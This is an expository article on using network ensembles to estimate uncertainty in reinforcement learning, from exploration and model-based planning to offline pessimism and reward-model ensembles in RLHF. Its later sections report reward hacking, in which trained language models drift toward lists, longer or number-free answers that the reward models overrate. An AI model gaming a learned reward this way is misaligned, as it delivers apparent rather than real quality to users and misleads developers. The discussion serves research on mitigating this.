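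On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than ordinary DQN, though its peak performance was about the same. The method's name refers to training each head on a different bootstrap sample, but performance was similar however much data the heads shared, so in the final version all of them trained on all the data. Osband and colleagues thought that random starting weights kept the heads different, and that training each head towards its own estimates of future value helped.

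The spread needs to be at least as wide as the correct posterior. If no head gives an untried action a high value, the agent may never try it and never find out that its estimates were wrong. If the spread is too wide, the agent can still learn, but it learns slowly because it keeps repeating poor actions that the data have already ruled out, as in the slot-machine example with dropout.

### Planning with several models of the world

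Agents can also learn to predict the effects of their actions, then plan with those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) does this with an ensemble, in a method called PETS. Each of five networks takes the current state and action and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The networks train on bootstrap samples, unlike the members of a deep ensemble.

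1. Propose many sequences of actions, concentrating on those similar to earlier sequences that did well.
2. For each sequence, create a set of imagined copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each particle to a network.
3. Draw each particle's next state from its network's prediction, and repeat to the end of the sequence.
4. Average the total reward over the particles.
5. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the real result and plan again.

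Chua and colleagues consider two versions of the third step. A particle can keep its network for the whole sequence or switch to a random one at each step. Suppose half the networks predict that a robot drifts 1 cm to the left per step and the other half predict 1 cm to the right. After ten steps, particles that keep their networks have drifted 10 cm left or right. If they switch, the left and right drifts mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the particles' positions is only 3.2 cm. The robot's real mechanics don't change from step to step, so keeping the network represents the agent's ignorance better. It also lets the builder separate the variance within each network's particles from the variance between networks.

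On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed 1/8 as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard methods that learn without a model of the world. Later methods have outperformed PETS. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) reports average returns 278% higher than those of PETS on a simulated walking task.

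PETS averages the predicted rewards, so it doesn't seek or avoid uncertainty for its own sake. The spread of the predictions still affects the plan, because a sequence of actions has a lower average reward if one of the five networks predicts that it ends in a fall. If the networks agree too closely, the planner tends to choose sequences whose rewards they all overestimate. If they disagree too much, the predicted outcomes vary so much that good and bad sequences have similar averages. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, which can disrupt planning even if the networks' means are reasonable.

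### Why the same spread becomes a penalty offline

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try new actions. A hospital might want to learn a treatment policy from old patient files this way. Standard value learning fails here because it repeatedly takes the highest estimated value among the possible next actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the estimated values of actions missing from the record can be high by accident, and the record has no data to correct them. Suppose ten unseen actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.54 on average, and the learning rule passes this error back to earlier decisions.

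The usual remedy is to subtract an amount that reflects the uncertainty from each action's predicted value, then choose the action with the highest result. Many exploring agents instead add such an amount.

| Action | Mean value | Spread | Mean plus spread | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Rarely tried | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

An agent that can experiment should try the second action. It loses a few turns and lowers its estimate if the action is bad, but benefits from then on if the action is good. An agent that can't experiment should choose the first action, because it would never get that correction and would repeat a mistake for every patient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes optimism as a reason to go beyond the existing data and pessimism as a reason to stay within them.

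Pessimism also comes with a guarantee. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of an action, $L(a)$ its lower bound, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are correct, $R(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$, and therefore

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - L(a^*).$$

The loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action. Gaps in the data about bad actions don't matter.

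Ensembles provide lower bounds in two common ways. *UNIQ* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's spread from the estimated value of the next state. SAC-N instead trains $N$ value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks on a simulated hopping robot, while a variant called EDAC, which rewards differences between the networks, needed fewer than 50 and did marginally better.

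Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates penalises uncertainty. If the estimates are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of 50 is on average $2.25\sigma$ below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is $3.04\sigma$ below it, so using ten times as many networks increases the penalty by only 35%. Increasing the spread of the 50 estimates by 35% has the same effect and takes much less computation. Forcing networks to differ often makes large image classifiers worse, but it helps here because the spread sets the strength of the penalty.

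If the ensemble's spread is too small on actions missing from the data, the agent chooses those actions because the penalty is too small to offset their overestimated values. If the spread is too large, the agent mostly copies the most common past decisions, even when the data contains evidence for better ones.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Training a language model from human feedback raises a similar problem. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developer then optimises the language model for that score. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to raise the score, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

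A reward model's score is the answer's real quality plus an error, so choosing high scores also selects for errors in the answer's favour. With 100 equally good answers and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the highest score exceeds the answer's real quality by about 2.5 on average. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it can train a model to write the kinds of answers the reward model scores too highly. The score then keeps rising while the quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

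Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \ldots, R_k$ of several reward models:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \ldots, R_k).$$

Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 4, 4 and 1, and answer B scores of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8.

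| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.60 | A |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 2.40 | B |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 2.80 | 2.60 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 2.59 | B |

The cautious rules are right to reject A if two of the models overrate it because it is long and the third doesn't, but they reject the better answer if the third model is wrong about A.

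Preference data determine only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt, so each model can add its own constant to all of those scores. If the third model's scores were 5 lower for both answers, they would always be the minimum, and the other two models would have no effect. Taking the mean avoids this, because a constant shifts the mean scores of both answers equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve the problem by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

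Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. An imagined adversary may shift weight towards the lower scores but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original weights. The worst the adversary can do is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them fixed, and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. If the scores are Gaussian, the result is the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. A related derivation without an adversary reverses the signs, which makes the variance a bonus instead of a penalty.

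The variance penalty can also push an answer's value below every model's score. For answer A, the exact formula and the Gaussian version both give 2.00 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives 1.27, but the Gaussian version gives −1, even though no model scored the answer below 1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few members can't show the shape of the distribution in detail.

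### What reward ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of human judges. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data with different seeds, and optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against those reward models.

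In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance led to no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules (the minimum and the variance penalty) reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

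With noisy labels, the members' variance grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning when the language model optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimising the mean evidently moved the model towards answers on which the members disagreed.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensemble members that shared pretraining with members that didn't. All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

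Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles with shared pretraining. In best-of-$n$ sampling for summaries, using the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% with an ensemble with separate pretraining. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. The rule for combining the scores mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

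The ensembles still failed when all the members made the same mistake. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. All the members rewarded these habits, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could discourage them.

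These results suggest that Coste and colleagues succeeded with a small KL penalty partly because of their simulation. Their noisy labels contained random mistakes, whereas human preferences can contain consistent ones, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every ensemble member learns these consistent mistakes, and optimisation then exaggerates them.

Later work has found ways to build reward ensembles with less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three scoring heads on one shared network also reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters worked better than ensembles of such heads. *RewardUQ* (2026) reports that ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, and that the models in the simplest ensembles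 differ only in their random seeds. If those seeds affect only the fine-tuning, this is the kind of ensemble that did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

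independent models. Four models in their tests were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. If every model overrates an answer by one point, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is one point better, so the scores alone can't reveal the error.

They also compared six ways of combining or selecting from five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and the ensemble chose one. The mean chose a correct solution 10.0% of the time, and the minimum and the variance penalty each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Ensembles of five chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models and overestimated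 the quality of their choices less. Only 41% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, which made the test hard for all the rules.

If the members' predictions vary too little, a penalty for disagreement has no effect on the answers that all the members overrate, and further optimisation produces more of them. If the predictions vary too much, the language model learns to give safe answers that resemble the training data instead of good but unusual ones. Changing $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty, but it can't create a penalty where the members agree.

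A developer therefore needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as exact answers in mathematics or human ratings of the highest-scoring outputs. Another reward model is a weaker check. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two held-out judges from different model families correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.
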